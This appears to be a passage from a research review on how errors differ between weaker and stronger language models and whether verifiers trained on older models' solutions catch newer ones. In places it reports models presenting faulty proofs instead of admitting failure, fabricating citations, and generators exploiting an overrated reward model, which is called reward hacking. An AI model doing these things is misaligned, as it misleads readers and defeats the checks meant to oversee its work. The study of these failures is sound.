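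The widest gap between weak and strong models is in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), where models judged which of two responses was better. On RewardBench, six frontier judges, including GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, averaged 89% accuracy, and five small open-weight judges averaged 66%. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers, but only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges.

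A correlation can be converted into nesting. If the weaker model's error rate is *a*, the stronger model's is *b* and their errors correlate at *r*, then

nesting = *a* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)/*b*).

With *a* = 0.34, *b* = 0.11 and *r* = 0.07, nesting is about 43%, meaning that the open-weight judge makes about 43% of the frontier judge's mistakes. The same formula gives 48% for two frontier judges with error rates of 11%. The open-weight judge's figure is nearly as high mostly because it makes so many mistakes overall.

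The table compares each estimate with what independent errors would give.

| Source | Weaker and stronger models | Test | Nesting | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | 1–3 billion and 7–9 billion parameters | 15 language tasks | 79% | 21% |
| Sheng and Lu | Old and new releases, five updates | MMLU-Pro | 78–89% | 59–72% |
| Chen | Llama-3.3-70B and Nemotron Super | MATH-500 | 80% | 24% |
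| Hossain and colleagues | Open-weight and frontier judges | RewardBench | 43% | 34% |

Nesting is above chance in every row of the table but never complete. It is lowest between small models and frontier models from other developers, perhaps the closest of these comparisons to a large jump in capability. However, the tasks differ too much for the table to show that nesting falls as the capability gap widens. *MUSCLE* (2024) even found that updates with larger gains lost fewer previously correct answers.

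The MMLU-Pro figures come from models that answered without reasoning first. Sheng and Lu also let the models write out solutions to GSM8K's school word problems. The upper bound on nesting there ranged from 59% to 83%, depending on the update. The exact values are uncertain because the paper excludes answers that ran too long.

### Noise and faulty answer keys

Some errors that seem new in a larger model are noise. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an early language model, in several sizes. Two copies of the same model that differed only in the random seed for their final training disagreed on about 8% of examples in MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Comparing one copy of each size would therefore turn up many errors that seem new but that another training run would remove.

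To average out this noise, Zhong and colleagues pretrained ten versions of each size and fine-tuned each version five times. On MNLI, the largest model was still worse than the smallest on at least 4% of examples, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. The researchers then checked by hand the examples that the small model nearly always got right and the large one nearly always got wrong. The official label was clearly correct for 66% of these, compared with 86% of the other examples, so bad labels explain some of the reversals but not most.

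Faulty answer keys can also inflate nesting, because every good model is marked wrong on the same faulty questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) reports seven MMLU-Pro questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong. For six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such errors matter more as models improve, and for a model marked wrong on 3.9% of questions, a key with errors in 1% of its answers could account for a quarter of the apparent failures. In Chen's data, though, at least one of the three models tested matched the key on every problem, so faulty keys probably explain little of the 80%.

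On multiple-choice tests, a preference for certain answer letters can also make two models fail on the same questions even if they share no gap in knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models that their overall skill didn't explain. The largest was a preference of this kind, which came mainly from one very small model.

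Studies of larger pools of models suggest less overlap. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) found that choosing the best model for each question would beat the best single model by 11.4 to 37.2 percentage points across five benchmarks. On one test with nine models, much of this advantage remained when the researchers took a majority vote over ten answers from each model. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that choosing among four models in the same way would gain 27.8 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Luck could explain a good part of that gain, because if three models guess at random on a four-option question, there is a 58% chance that at least one is right. Still, the best model in a pool evidently fails on many questions that some weaker model can answer.

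### Tasks where larger models do worse

On a few tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example from 2023, hindsight neglect. Each question describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether taking the bet was right, which depends on the bet's expected value. The examples in the prompt are answered correctly but are misleading, because their answers also fit the rule "judge by the outcome". In the test question, that rule gives the wrong answer. Accuracy was near chance for small models and fell below it once training used about 10²² arithmetic operations.

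This example shows how nesting can make a weak model look more useful than it is. A model that guesses gets about half of the questions wrong, so it appears to cover half of the larger model's errors even though it isn't reasoning from hindsight. Its solutions might contain few examples of that mistake for a labeller to mark.

Later studies find that larger models do worse than smaller ones on a minority of questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 such problems, which made up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. Small models averaged 66.1% on these and large models 41.5%, though the gap partly reflects how the study chose the problems. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found 375 such cases among models that process both images and text. Some persisted when both the smaller and the larger model reasoned step by step.

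More reasoning can also cause failures. Accuracy on the inverse scaling tasks from 2023 declined little as models reasoned for longer, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested models such as Claude Opus 4 and o3 on newly constructed tasks and found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy. Old tests can therefore miss weaknesses that appear only when a model reasons at length, and a weaker model that never reasons at length may make no such errors to label.

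### The same answer from different steps

All these comparisons use final answers, but a PRM is trained on steps. Suppose a shop cuts the price of an $80 coat by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. The final price is $75, but two models both answer $80. One writes that the two changes cancel out. The other correctly reduces the price to $60 but then adds 25% of the original price. Comparing final answers would count these as the same error, but a verifier trained only on the first solution would have no example of the second mistake.

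*Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) deliberately generates different lines of reasoning that lead to the same wrong answer, by asking a language model for several plausible ways a seventh-grade student could reach it. This is difficult. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the correct answer, 10, and then added a step to force the student's answer, 4.

Within one problem, a shared wrong answer is still a useful clue that two solutions failed for the same reason. *Leveraging Error Diversity in Group Rollouts for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 32 solutions to each of its competition problems and had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether pairs of wrong solutions failed for the same basic reason. On most of the 127 usable problems, solutions with the same wrong answer shared a cause more often than solutions with different wrong answers. But the study did not compare weaker models with stronger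 ones, and a weak and a strong model may be less likely to reach the same answer in the same way.

Some wrong answers don't come from a wrong step. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) describes 31 logic problems on which Claude Sonnet 4 got every step right and then stated the wrong result. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps in long reasoning the final answer depended on and found that most of the wrong steps played no part in it. A manual check of such steps found that the model had usually switched to another approach or corrected itself. Scoring only final answers therefore misses most of the wrong steps that a PRM would have to judge.

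Even if a weaker model fails on every question that a stronger model does, a verifier trained on the weaker model's reasoning may be unprepared for the stronger model's mistakes, because the two models may fail for different reasons. The verifier may also be prepared for a mistake on a question the weaker model got right, if it has seen the same type of mistake on other questions.

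## How the kinds of reasoning error change as models improve

A model's errors can change in three ways as it improves. The proportions of familiar errors may shift, for instance if arithmetic slips become rarer and overlooked cases more common. A familiar error may appear inside a longer and more coherent argument. The model may also start doing something new, such as citing research papers, and make new kinds of mistakes in doing it.

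### How researchers sort errors

Counting errors by kind requires a taxonomy, a set of categories with rules for assigning errors to them. One way to make a taxonomy is to read failures and group similar ones by hand. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with 583 MATH problems that Llama-3.3-70B got wrong and arrived at 21 categories.

Larger collections need a model to label the errors. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models. GPT-4o described the errors in each solution, often more than one, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions by meaning into 39 groups. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a model instead named only the first major error in each failure, comparing the failed answer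 with correct answers from other models where these existed. The model then merged the names into broader categories over several passes. About 7,000 failures by 83 models produced 17 categories, of which logical reasoning errors were the most common.

Labelling only the first error in each solution can make a type of error seem to become more common when it hasn't. Suppose a weaker model misreads 40 of every 100 problems and, independently, miscounts in 30 of every 100. If the misreading always comes first, the labels show 40 misreadings and 18 miscounts. A stronger model misreads only 5 problems but miscounts as often as before, so its labels show 5 misreadings and, on average, 28.5 miscounts. Miscounts have risen from 31% of the labels to 85%. PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first wrong step for most of the project, so some errors that look new in a stronger model may already be present,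 unlabelled, in current models' solutions.

Whether an error counts as new also depends on how broad the categories are. Wrongly swapping the order of two infinite sums is a new error if the taxonomy has a category for each theorem, but not if it has a single category for logical errors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) sorts failures by the type of reasoning involved and by whether the failure is fundamental to the models' design, specific to one application or a matter of unstable performance. These categories are so broad that almost any future mistake could fit into them. For a verifier, a more useful way to sort errors is by what it has to check to catch them, because redoing a multiplication takes different skills from checking that a theorem applies.

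Model annotators also make mistakes. In a test by Sun, Yin and colleagues, GPT-4o categorized errors correctly 36% of the time when the categories were predefined and 83% when they were derived from the errors themselves. In *REASONINGLENS*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in long reasoning and asked five models to find them. The best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found 88% of the needless repetition but only 48% of the logical errors. A model's count may therefore understate logical errors, which are the most likely to matter in stronger models.

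### Shifts in the proportions of familiar errors

Sun, Yin and colleagues conclude that as models improve, their errors shift from basic computational slips to subtler failures of reasoning. Misunderstandings of the problem fell from 10,907 with GPT-3.5-turbo to 1,699 with the later o1-mini, or from 11.9% of errors to 4.8%. These figures imply that total errors fell from about 91,000 to 35,000. Misunderstandings fell by 84% and all other errors by about 58%.

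The paper's clearest example of a new error is a failure to analyse boundary conditions, such as forgetting to check the endpoints of an interval. This made up 2.3% of GPT-4o's errors and none of GPT-3.5-turbo's. But it's hard to believe that GPT-3.5-turbo never overlooked a boundary case in some 91,000 errors. The clustering may have put such cases in a similar category, such as incomplete consideration of constraints. GPT-3.5-turbo may also have gone wrong before it reached the step where the boundary mattered.

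Other studies don't show a simple shift away from calculation slips as models improve. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (2025), computational and logical errors each made up 30% of a DeepSeek model's errors, compared with 5% and 39% for GPT-4o-mini. *DeduCE* (2025) found more calculation errors than errors of logic or understanding in models tested on altered versions of existing problems.

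*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports human annotations of the long reasoning in DeltaBench. Calculation errors made up 17.9% of the errors by QwQ-32B-Preview but only 3.1% of those by DeepSeek-R1. Both are reasoning models, so reasoning at length does not by itself eliminate calculation errors.

Much of the shift could also come from a change in which problems the models fail on. A stronger model fails mainly on hard problems, which may produce a different mix of errors in any model. Suppose that slips cause 90% of failures on easy problems and 40% on hard ones, for both a weaker and a stronger model. The weaker model fails on 500 easy problems and 800 hard ones, so slips cause 770 of its 1,300 failures, or 59%. The stronger model fails on 50 easy problems and 400 hard ones, so slips cause 205 of its 450 failures,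 or 46%. The share of slips falls even though both models make the same mix of errors at each level of difficulty.

Good evidence shows that the mix of reasoning errors depends on the problems a model is given. GPT-4o made more varied errors on MATH than on easier sets of word problems. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) changed only the size of the numbers in its questions, which should not affect the logic needed to solve them, yet logical errors became more common in every model tested except GPT-4o. Gemma 2 2B's logical error rate rose by 14 percentage points.

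*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) generates problems at graded levels of complexity. One task was to find the rank of a matrix, which takes a long but routine calculation. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers, calculation fell from about 65% of the reasoning at the lowest level to below 40% at the highest, while guesses about the answer took up a larger share. The calculations that remained were more accurate. So harder problems alone, with no improvement in the model, shifted its errors from slips in calculation towards faulty shortcuts.

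This is fairly encouraging for targeted data collection. If difficulty produces these errors, labellers can get examples by giving current models harder problems, provided someone can still check the solutions. If a familiar error merely becomes more common, developers can give existing examples of it more weight in training.

One experiment suggests that older models' errors do carry information about newer models. Sun, Yin and colleagues added descriptions of relevant past errors by other models to the prompts of three Qwen3 models. The models' accuracy on MATH rose by 3.7 to 5.9 percentage points. However, GPT-4o wrote these descriptions with access to the correct answers, and many of the descriptions concerned MATH problems, so some of the gain may have come from hints about the solutions.

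### Consistent and random errors

Another way to classify errors is to ask whether the model repeats them when it tries again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. A score of 0 means the model always makes the same mistake, and a score of 1 means its errors are entirely inconsistent.

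Suppose two models each answer a four-option question correctly 40% of the time. When the first is wrong, it always chooses B. Using squared error, its bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 and its variance is 0.48, so its error-incoherence is 0.48 / (0.72 + 0.48) = 0.4. The second model spreads its wrong answers evenly over the three wrong options. Its bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 and its variance is 0.72, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.6. Both models have a total error of 1.2.

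Hägele and colleagues found that errors on science questions, coding tasks and safety tests became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models generally reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still less consistent.

The effect of scale was less clear. In the Qwen3 family, tested up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. On graduate-level science questions, models of every size were about equally inconsistent when they reasoned for the same length. The length of the task therefore seems to matter more than the size of the model.

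If stronger models take on longer tasks, their errors may become more random and so harder to collect. A labeller soon finds a consistent error because it turns up in most samples, whereas random errors differ between attempts, so a fixed labelling budget covers fewer of them. But developers can reduce random errors without a verifier. Averaging the answers from several attempts cut the variance in proportion to the number of attempts and left the bias unchanged. This works when answers are easy to compare, which proofs generally aren't.

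The study scored answers and test results, not reasoning steps, so these results don't show whether the models made new kinds of error. Ten different wrong answers could come from ten ordinary arithmetic slips or from one misused theorem.

### Familiar errors in longer arguments

Proofs show the reasoning more clearly, though grading them takes expertise. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded models' proofs for the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25% and every other model scored less than 5%. Enterprise DNA reported that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 olympiad.

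A jury of three models graded the 2026 proofs, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tested graders on 48 solutions based on the 2025 problems, with errors inserted on purpose. Agreement between experts was 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no model tested did as well. The improvement from 2025 to 2026 is far too large to be explained by the difference in grading, but a jury of models may not reliably identify the errors that remain.

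With earlier models, people could usually tell whether a proof was right. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of model-written proofs, human judges marked fewer than 3% of them as uncertain. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) notes that when models in that collection couldn't solve a problem, they tended to write a faulty proof instead of reporting that they couldn't solve it.

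Research problems show what such failures look like in longer arguments. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, set AI systems ten problems from their own unpublished research. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, read the mathematicians' comments on the failed attempts and identified four patterns:

- **Citation fabrication.** The proof relies on a paper or lemma that doesn't exist.
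- **Premise smuggling.** It presents an important unproved claim as background knowledge.
- **Silent reformulation.** It solves an easier problem than the one asked.
- **Compatibility gaps.** It handles each part correctly but never shows that the parts fit together.

They then examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found premise smuggling in all of them. One problem was to determine whether two probability distributions from quantum field theory are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same events. One proof cited a closely related equivalence as "a fundamental result", although it is false in three dimensions, and valid reasoning from that premise led to the wrong answer. Eight proofs across three problems are too few to show how common each pattern is, but they show that a mid-range model of 2025 already made this kind of error.

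*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four stronger systems on a second set of problems, and the referees found much the same. At least two experts read each of the 39 solutions. Many solutions explained the routine parts in great detail but covered the hardest steps only briefly, sometimes with just a reference to "standard arguments".

Unjustified steps are an old kind of error, and existing training data contains many examples. A verifier can often check such a step in a short competition solution by working it out, but checking one in a research proof requires knowledge of the field or the ability to recognise which of many plausible claims needs a proof. More examples of skipped steps in school algebra are unlikely to teach a verifier either of these.

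Reformulations and compatibility gaps are also difficult for process supervision because every intermediate step can be correct. The only wrong step may be the last, which states a conclusion that the earlier steps don't establish. To detect the error, a verifier has to compare the last step with the original question and all the steps in between.

Some of this subtlety may come from filtering. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes how companies and academic teams use other models to check a model's work and push it to try again. Errors left in the finished proof have escaped those checks, so they would look subtle even if the model that wrote the proof made mostly obvious mistakes.

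Current generators can produce these errors, but most of today's step-labelled data would miss them. The large collections consist mainly of short solutions to problems with known answers, and experts who can label research proofs are scarce. The difficulty of judging examples therefore limits collection more than the generators' ability does. DeepSeekMath-V2 shows, however, that labelling whole proofs is possible at competition level.

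### Errors that arrive with new behaviour

Reasoning models question their own work, so they can find the right answer and then abandon it, an error that a model can't make if it writes its solution straight through. In *OMEGA*, DeepSeek-R1 made few errors overall at the lowest level of complexity, but in about 38% of its wrong responses there, it had reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. In other responses, it never found the answer and went from one flawed attempt to another.

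DeltaBench's taxonomy of 23 specific error types includes a group for errors of reflection, where the model reviews its earlier work. He et al. found that about 68% of reflections were useless and 27% of the sections of reasoning were redundant. Their annotators recorded both whether each section was correct and whether it was useful. Ordinary step labels record only correctness, so they don't mark redundancy.

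Abandoning a correct answer resembles older kinds of error, because the model often has to justify the change by writing something false, such as a claim that its earlier calculation contained an error. A verifier that can redo the calculation could catch this even if its training data contained no examples of a model changing its answer. This is difficult because the calculation may be thousands of words back.

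Tool use adds errors such as calling the wrong program or leaving out a necessary call. *ErrorAtlas* has a category for these errors, but its data includes a benchmark designed to test such calls, so the category isn't evidence that the errors became more common as models improved. To judge a tool call, a verifier needs information about what the tool does and what it returned.

Citations create a similar problem. In the first set of First Proof problems, some attempts cited lemmas that don't exist. In the second set, some solutions cited real papers that didn't contain the claimed results, even though several of the systems tried to check their citations. A verifier that is given only the problem and the earlier steps, as Balcan and colleagues assume, can't tell whether a little-known paper contains a certain lemma. More labelled examples won't fix this, because the verifier needs to look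 the paper up.

These errors can also become less common quickly. First Proof (2026) found that by October 2026 the leading models cited the literature much better than before. Reviewers still judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven of ten for a system that combined it with other models. But as First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) explains, the reviewers scored attribution separately from correctness, so a poor score could mean missing credit rather than a false step. A verifier trained mainly on invented references from February might have targeted an error that was already becoming less common by autumn.

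Data collected before models show a behaviour will usually lack the errors that behaviour causes, though collectors can sometimes produce those errors early. Before reasoning models appeared, someone could have prompted an ordinary model to doubt its correct answers and labelled the results. But they would have had to guess that later models would do this unprompted.

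## Verifiers trained on older models and tested on newer ones

Knowing how errors change doesn't show whether a verifier would catch the new ones. The shelf-life study by Singh and colleagues tests this most directly, but on judges that compare complete answers, not on PRMs. There is less evidence on PRMs, and it comes mostly from experiments designed mainly to study something else.

### The shelf-life experiment

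Singh and colleagues sorted nine open-weight models into two groups by their accuracy on DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style problems with known answers. On a single attempt, the four older, weaker models were right 17% to 26% of the time, and the five newer, stronger ones were right 42% to 50% of the time. The older models came out between June and October 2024 and the newer ones between September 2024 and March 2025, so the two groups are less than a year apart.

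Each test item pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The same model wrote both, so a judge can't succeed by recognising which model wrote which answer. The judge sees every pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the correct answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

The judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B. Each was trained on answers from three generators in one group, none of which was its own base model. GPT-4o wrote sample judgments for the training pairs. Each judgment consisted of an explanation and a verdict. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learns to imitate the judgments with correct verdicts. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer those judgments to ones with incorrect verdicts. A third recipe combines SFT and DPO.

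The study has two main measures of how well a judge copes with newer models:

- **Future-proofing** is the old-trained judge's accuracy on new answers minus its accuracy on old answers.
- **Refresh gain** is the new-trained judge's accuracy on new answers minus the old-trained judge's accuracy on the same answers.

"Old-trained" means trained on answers from the older group. The table shows accuracy in per cent on questions that were not in the training data, and gives the two measures in percentage points.

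| Judge | Recipe | Old-trained, old answers | Old-trained, new answers | New-trained, new answers | Future-proofing | Refresh gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | −4.1 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 | −5.5 | +7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 | −3.2 | +4.0 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 | −4.0 | +2.0 |
| Ministral-8B | DPO | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 | −1.6 | +4.3 |
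| Ministral-8B | Both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 | −3.5 | +7.6 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Mistral-24B | DPO | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 | −3.2 | +4.4 |
| Mistral-24B | Both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 | −6.2 | +5.9 |

Future-proofing is negative in all nine cases, and the refresh gain is always positive. The 7.6-point gain belongs to Ministral-8B with the combined recipe, but the paper's text attributes it to Mistral-24B with DPO and concludes that larger judges benefit more from new data. With DPO alone, the two judges gained almost the same amount, so the results show no clear effect of size.

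### What old training data is worth on new answers

Future-proofing compares the same judge's scores on old and new test pairs, so it can't separate the effect of outdated training data from that of harder test pairs. The new pairs seem to be harder. Even before training as judges, the three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on new answers than on old ones. Their average loss was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the judges trained on older models' answers. Most of the negative future-proofing values would therefore probably have appeared even if everything the judges learned had carried over to the newer models.

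The refresh gain is a better measure of how much accuracy is lost by training on outdated data, because only the training answers change while the test pairs, base model and recipe stay the same. It averages 4.1 points. Training on old answers raised accuracy over the untrained judge by an average of 19.3 points on new answers and 19.4 on old ones. So the old data gave about five-sixths of the improvement on new answers that new data would have given, although the share ranged from 47% for Llama with DPO to 98% for Llama with SFT.

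Part of the refresh gain may come from new answers being better training material in general. That can't explain all of it, because judges trained on new answers did 1.1 points worse on old answers, on average, than judges trained on old ones. If matching the training answers to the test answers helps equally for old and new answers, the match accounts for about 2.6 points of the gain and general quality for the other 1.5.

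These results count against the strong form of premise 3, that a verifier is reliable only on reasoning like that in its training examples. A verifier that had learned only the typical mistakes of the models that produced its training data would presumably have lost far more than a sixth of its improvement.

The losses were smaller on MMLU-Pro, whose multiple-choice questions depend more on knowledge. For the two judges tested, future-proofing there ranged from −0.1 to −1.8 points and the refresh gain from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

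Unfamiliar questions lowered judges' scores about as much as unfamiliar generators did. On answers from the older models, judges trained on those models scored an average of 4.6 points lower when the question was new than when it had appeared in training. Refreshing the training data with newer models' answers raised scores by 6.2 points on training questions and 4.1 points on new ones. Some of the benefit of new data therefore seems to come from having seen newer models answer the same question, which won't help with new questions.

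The researchers' choice of questions makes the experiment easier than a real succession of models. They used a generator's answers to a question only if its 20 attempts included both correct and incorrect ones, and they gave both groups the same questions. So for every question, at least one older model had found a correct answer. Using the same questions keeps the comparison fair, but it leaves out the problems that only the newer models can solve, where new strategies are most likely to appear.

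The training data had a similar gap. Singh and colleagues kept a training pair only if GPT-4o reached the correct verdict in some samples and the wrong one in others, so even the new data excluded mistakes that GPT-4o never detected. Fresh labels from experts might therefore help more than the gain from refreshing the data suggests.

### Updating an old judge

Developers may prefer to update an existing judge instead of training another from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with the DPO judges, giving each judge trained on old answers one pass through the new ones, while judges trained on the new answers from scratch got three. Their accuracy scores on new answers don't support their conclusion that, for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, updating largely removes the advantage of training from scratch.

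| Judge | Old-trained | Updated | New-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 40.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 59.2 |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 69.7 |

Updating recovered just under half of the refresh gain for Llama, none of it for Ministral and about a sixth for Mistral-24B. The paper's error seems to come from a misreading of its chart. The chart's values of 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points are the updated judges' leads over the old-trained ones, but the text presents them as how far the updated judges still trail the new-trained ones. That gap is actually 3.7 to 4.3 points.

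Ministral's result also shows that the future-proofing measure can be misleading, because it improves when a judge gets worse on old answers. The update raised it from −1.6 to −0.4, but the judge was no better on new answers and 1.1 points worse on old ones.

On questions from the training set, updating recovered between a third and a half of the refresh gain. A setting that let the judges move further from their starting point helped Llama a little more, but it left the other two judges worse on new answers than before the update. More passes, or a mixture of old and new answers, might work better. Still, the continual updating that Zheng and colleagues recommend may be less of a shortcut than it sounds, at least for judges of this size.

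### Process reward models on another model's solutions

Lightman and colleagues, who created PRM800K, tested their PRM on unfamiliar questions but not on solutions from an unfamiliar generator. The 224 questions came from recent American physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, all released after the team had assembled the pretraining data. The PRM still chose better solutions than an outcome reward model or a majority vote.

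A change of generator caused more trouble for Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They trained a PRM on PRM800K to choose among solutions by a version of Google's PaLM 2, and found the data "largely ineffective". Simply picking the highest-scoring solution was enough to exploit the PRM, because some wrong solutions scored very well. They suspected a mismatch between the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K and those of PaLM 2, and switched to labels based on PaLM 2's own completions. Because GPT-4 was also the stronger model, the case shows at most that a PRM can fail on a different generator, and doesn't test whether it fails on a stronger one.

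*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* trains a PRM on solutions by DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which scores 42.8% on MATH, and tests it on solutions by a stronger model, OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B. The stronger model scores 66.2% on MATH500 without the PRM and 70.4% when the PRM chooses the best of eight solutions, so labels from the weaker model were still useful.

Choosing from 64 solutions gave no further improvement. Two other PRMs, trained on the same solutions with simpler labelling rules, lost about a point between 16 and 64 solutions. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also a wrong one that the PRM overrates. The paper calls this reward hacking and links it to the use of a weak reward model with a strong generator. But it reports the same problem when PRMs trained on DeepSeek's solutions scored solutions from DeepSeek itself, so the stronger generator may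 not be the cause.

Another of the paper's experiments used reward models trained on a weaker Mistral model's solutions to judge solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. The PRMs' results improved slowly as the number of solutions grew, while the outcome reward model's results got worse. This is one case, but it suggests that what a verifier learns from steps may carry over to a new generator better than what it learns from final answers.

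Labels based on completions, like OmegaPRM's, tie a PRM closely to one model. In *PRM-BAS*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM to predict how often a particular vision-language model will reach the right answer from a given point. They chose this target over the correctness of each step because newer models sometimes recover from a wrong step. They report that the PRM still works well with models of other sizes and designs.

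A PRM trained on an older model can plausibly guide a stronger one as long as the same steps lead to higher success rates for both. Suppose the older model finishes correctly 20% of the time from step A and 60% of the time from step B. If the stronger model succeeds 50% of the time from A and 90% from B, the PRM's predictions are too low, but it still correctly chooses B. If the stronger model instead succeeds 95% of the time from A and 90% from B, perhaps because A begins a powerful method that the older model couldn't carry out, the PRM will still choose B and reject the better strategy.

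Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, changed both the subject and the generator. They used a PRM trained on mathematics to choose among computer programs, and compared its choices with a majority vote. Across four coding benchmarks, the PRM beat the majority vote by an average of about 4.7 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 2.4 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 1.1 for QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. The PRM chose from four programs per problem for QwQ and eight for the other two, which may explain some of the drop from 2.4 to 1.1.

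The same paper concludes that PRMs prefer responses with "similar underlying patterns". Chen and colleagues scored the similarity between mathematics solutions and programs, based on which of a reference model's weights each text activates. The score was 30.95 when PRMs had selected both sets and 26.75 when they had selected neither. The study didn't measure whether the selected responses resembled the PRMs' training data. Correct solutions may resemble one another more than incorrect ones do, in which case any good verifier would produce this result.

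### Formatting as a possible cause

*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper difference between ordinary models and reasoning models. The study used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, a leading PRM, to guide seven generators. At each step, the generator wrote five continuations and the PRM picked one to keep. The table, calculated from the paper's scores, shows the percentage-point change from a single unguided attempt.

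| Generator | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Standard | +6.4 | +2.8 | +1.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | Standard | +7.6 | +14.6 | +5.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | Standard | +2.6 | +9.2 | +4.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Standard | +7.8 | +12.0 | +8.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | +17.5 | −4.6 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | −2.6 | −1.2 | −4.2 |
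| GPT-OSS-20B | Reasoning | −0.9 | −2.0 | −0.7 |

Guidance helped the standard models in every case and hurt the reasoning models in eight of nine. The exception is the largest gain in the table, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that PRMs consistently fail to help reasoning models. Several of the losses are also small. A drop of 1.2 points on MATH500, for example, is six problems.

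Greater ability doesn't explain why guidance worked less well on reasoning models. Without guidance, the distilled Llama model scored lower than Qwen2.5-Math-7B on all three benchmarks, yet guidance hurt it on two of them. Dontsov and colleagues also note that DeepSeekMath had gone through reinforcement learning and still benefited from guidance. They therefore suspect that the cause is the long thinking that reasoning models write before an answer.

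They tried to predict the PRM's scores from the activity in each of its layers, using a linear formula. When the PRM scored output from standard models, its early layers predicted almost nothing, and the predictions became accurate only in the second half of the network. When it scored output from reasoning models, its second layer already explained more than 60% of the variation in scores. Early layers mostly carry surface information, so this result suggests that the PRM's scores for reasoning models follow surface features of the text.

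They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, each of which ideally responds to one kind of content. From 32,768 features in a middle layer, they picked the 50 that most reliably responded more strongly to reasoning models' text than to standard models' text. Of these, 40 responded to spacing, punctuation, special characters and similar details, and 10 to mathematical content.

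This is the source of the paper's 80% figure, which doesn't mean that 80% of what the PRM uses is formatting. The researchers selected features that distinguish two kinds of text with different formatting, so formatting features should be expected among them. The paper shows that the PRM detects the unfamiliar format, but not that the format causes the failure, because the researchers didn't test whether switching these features off would change the PRM's scores or restore the benefit of guidance.

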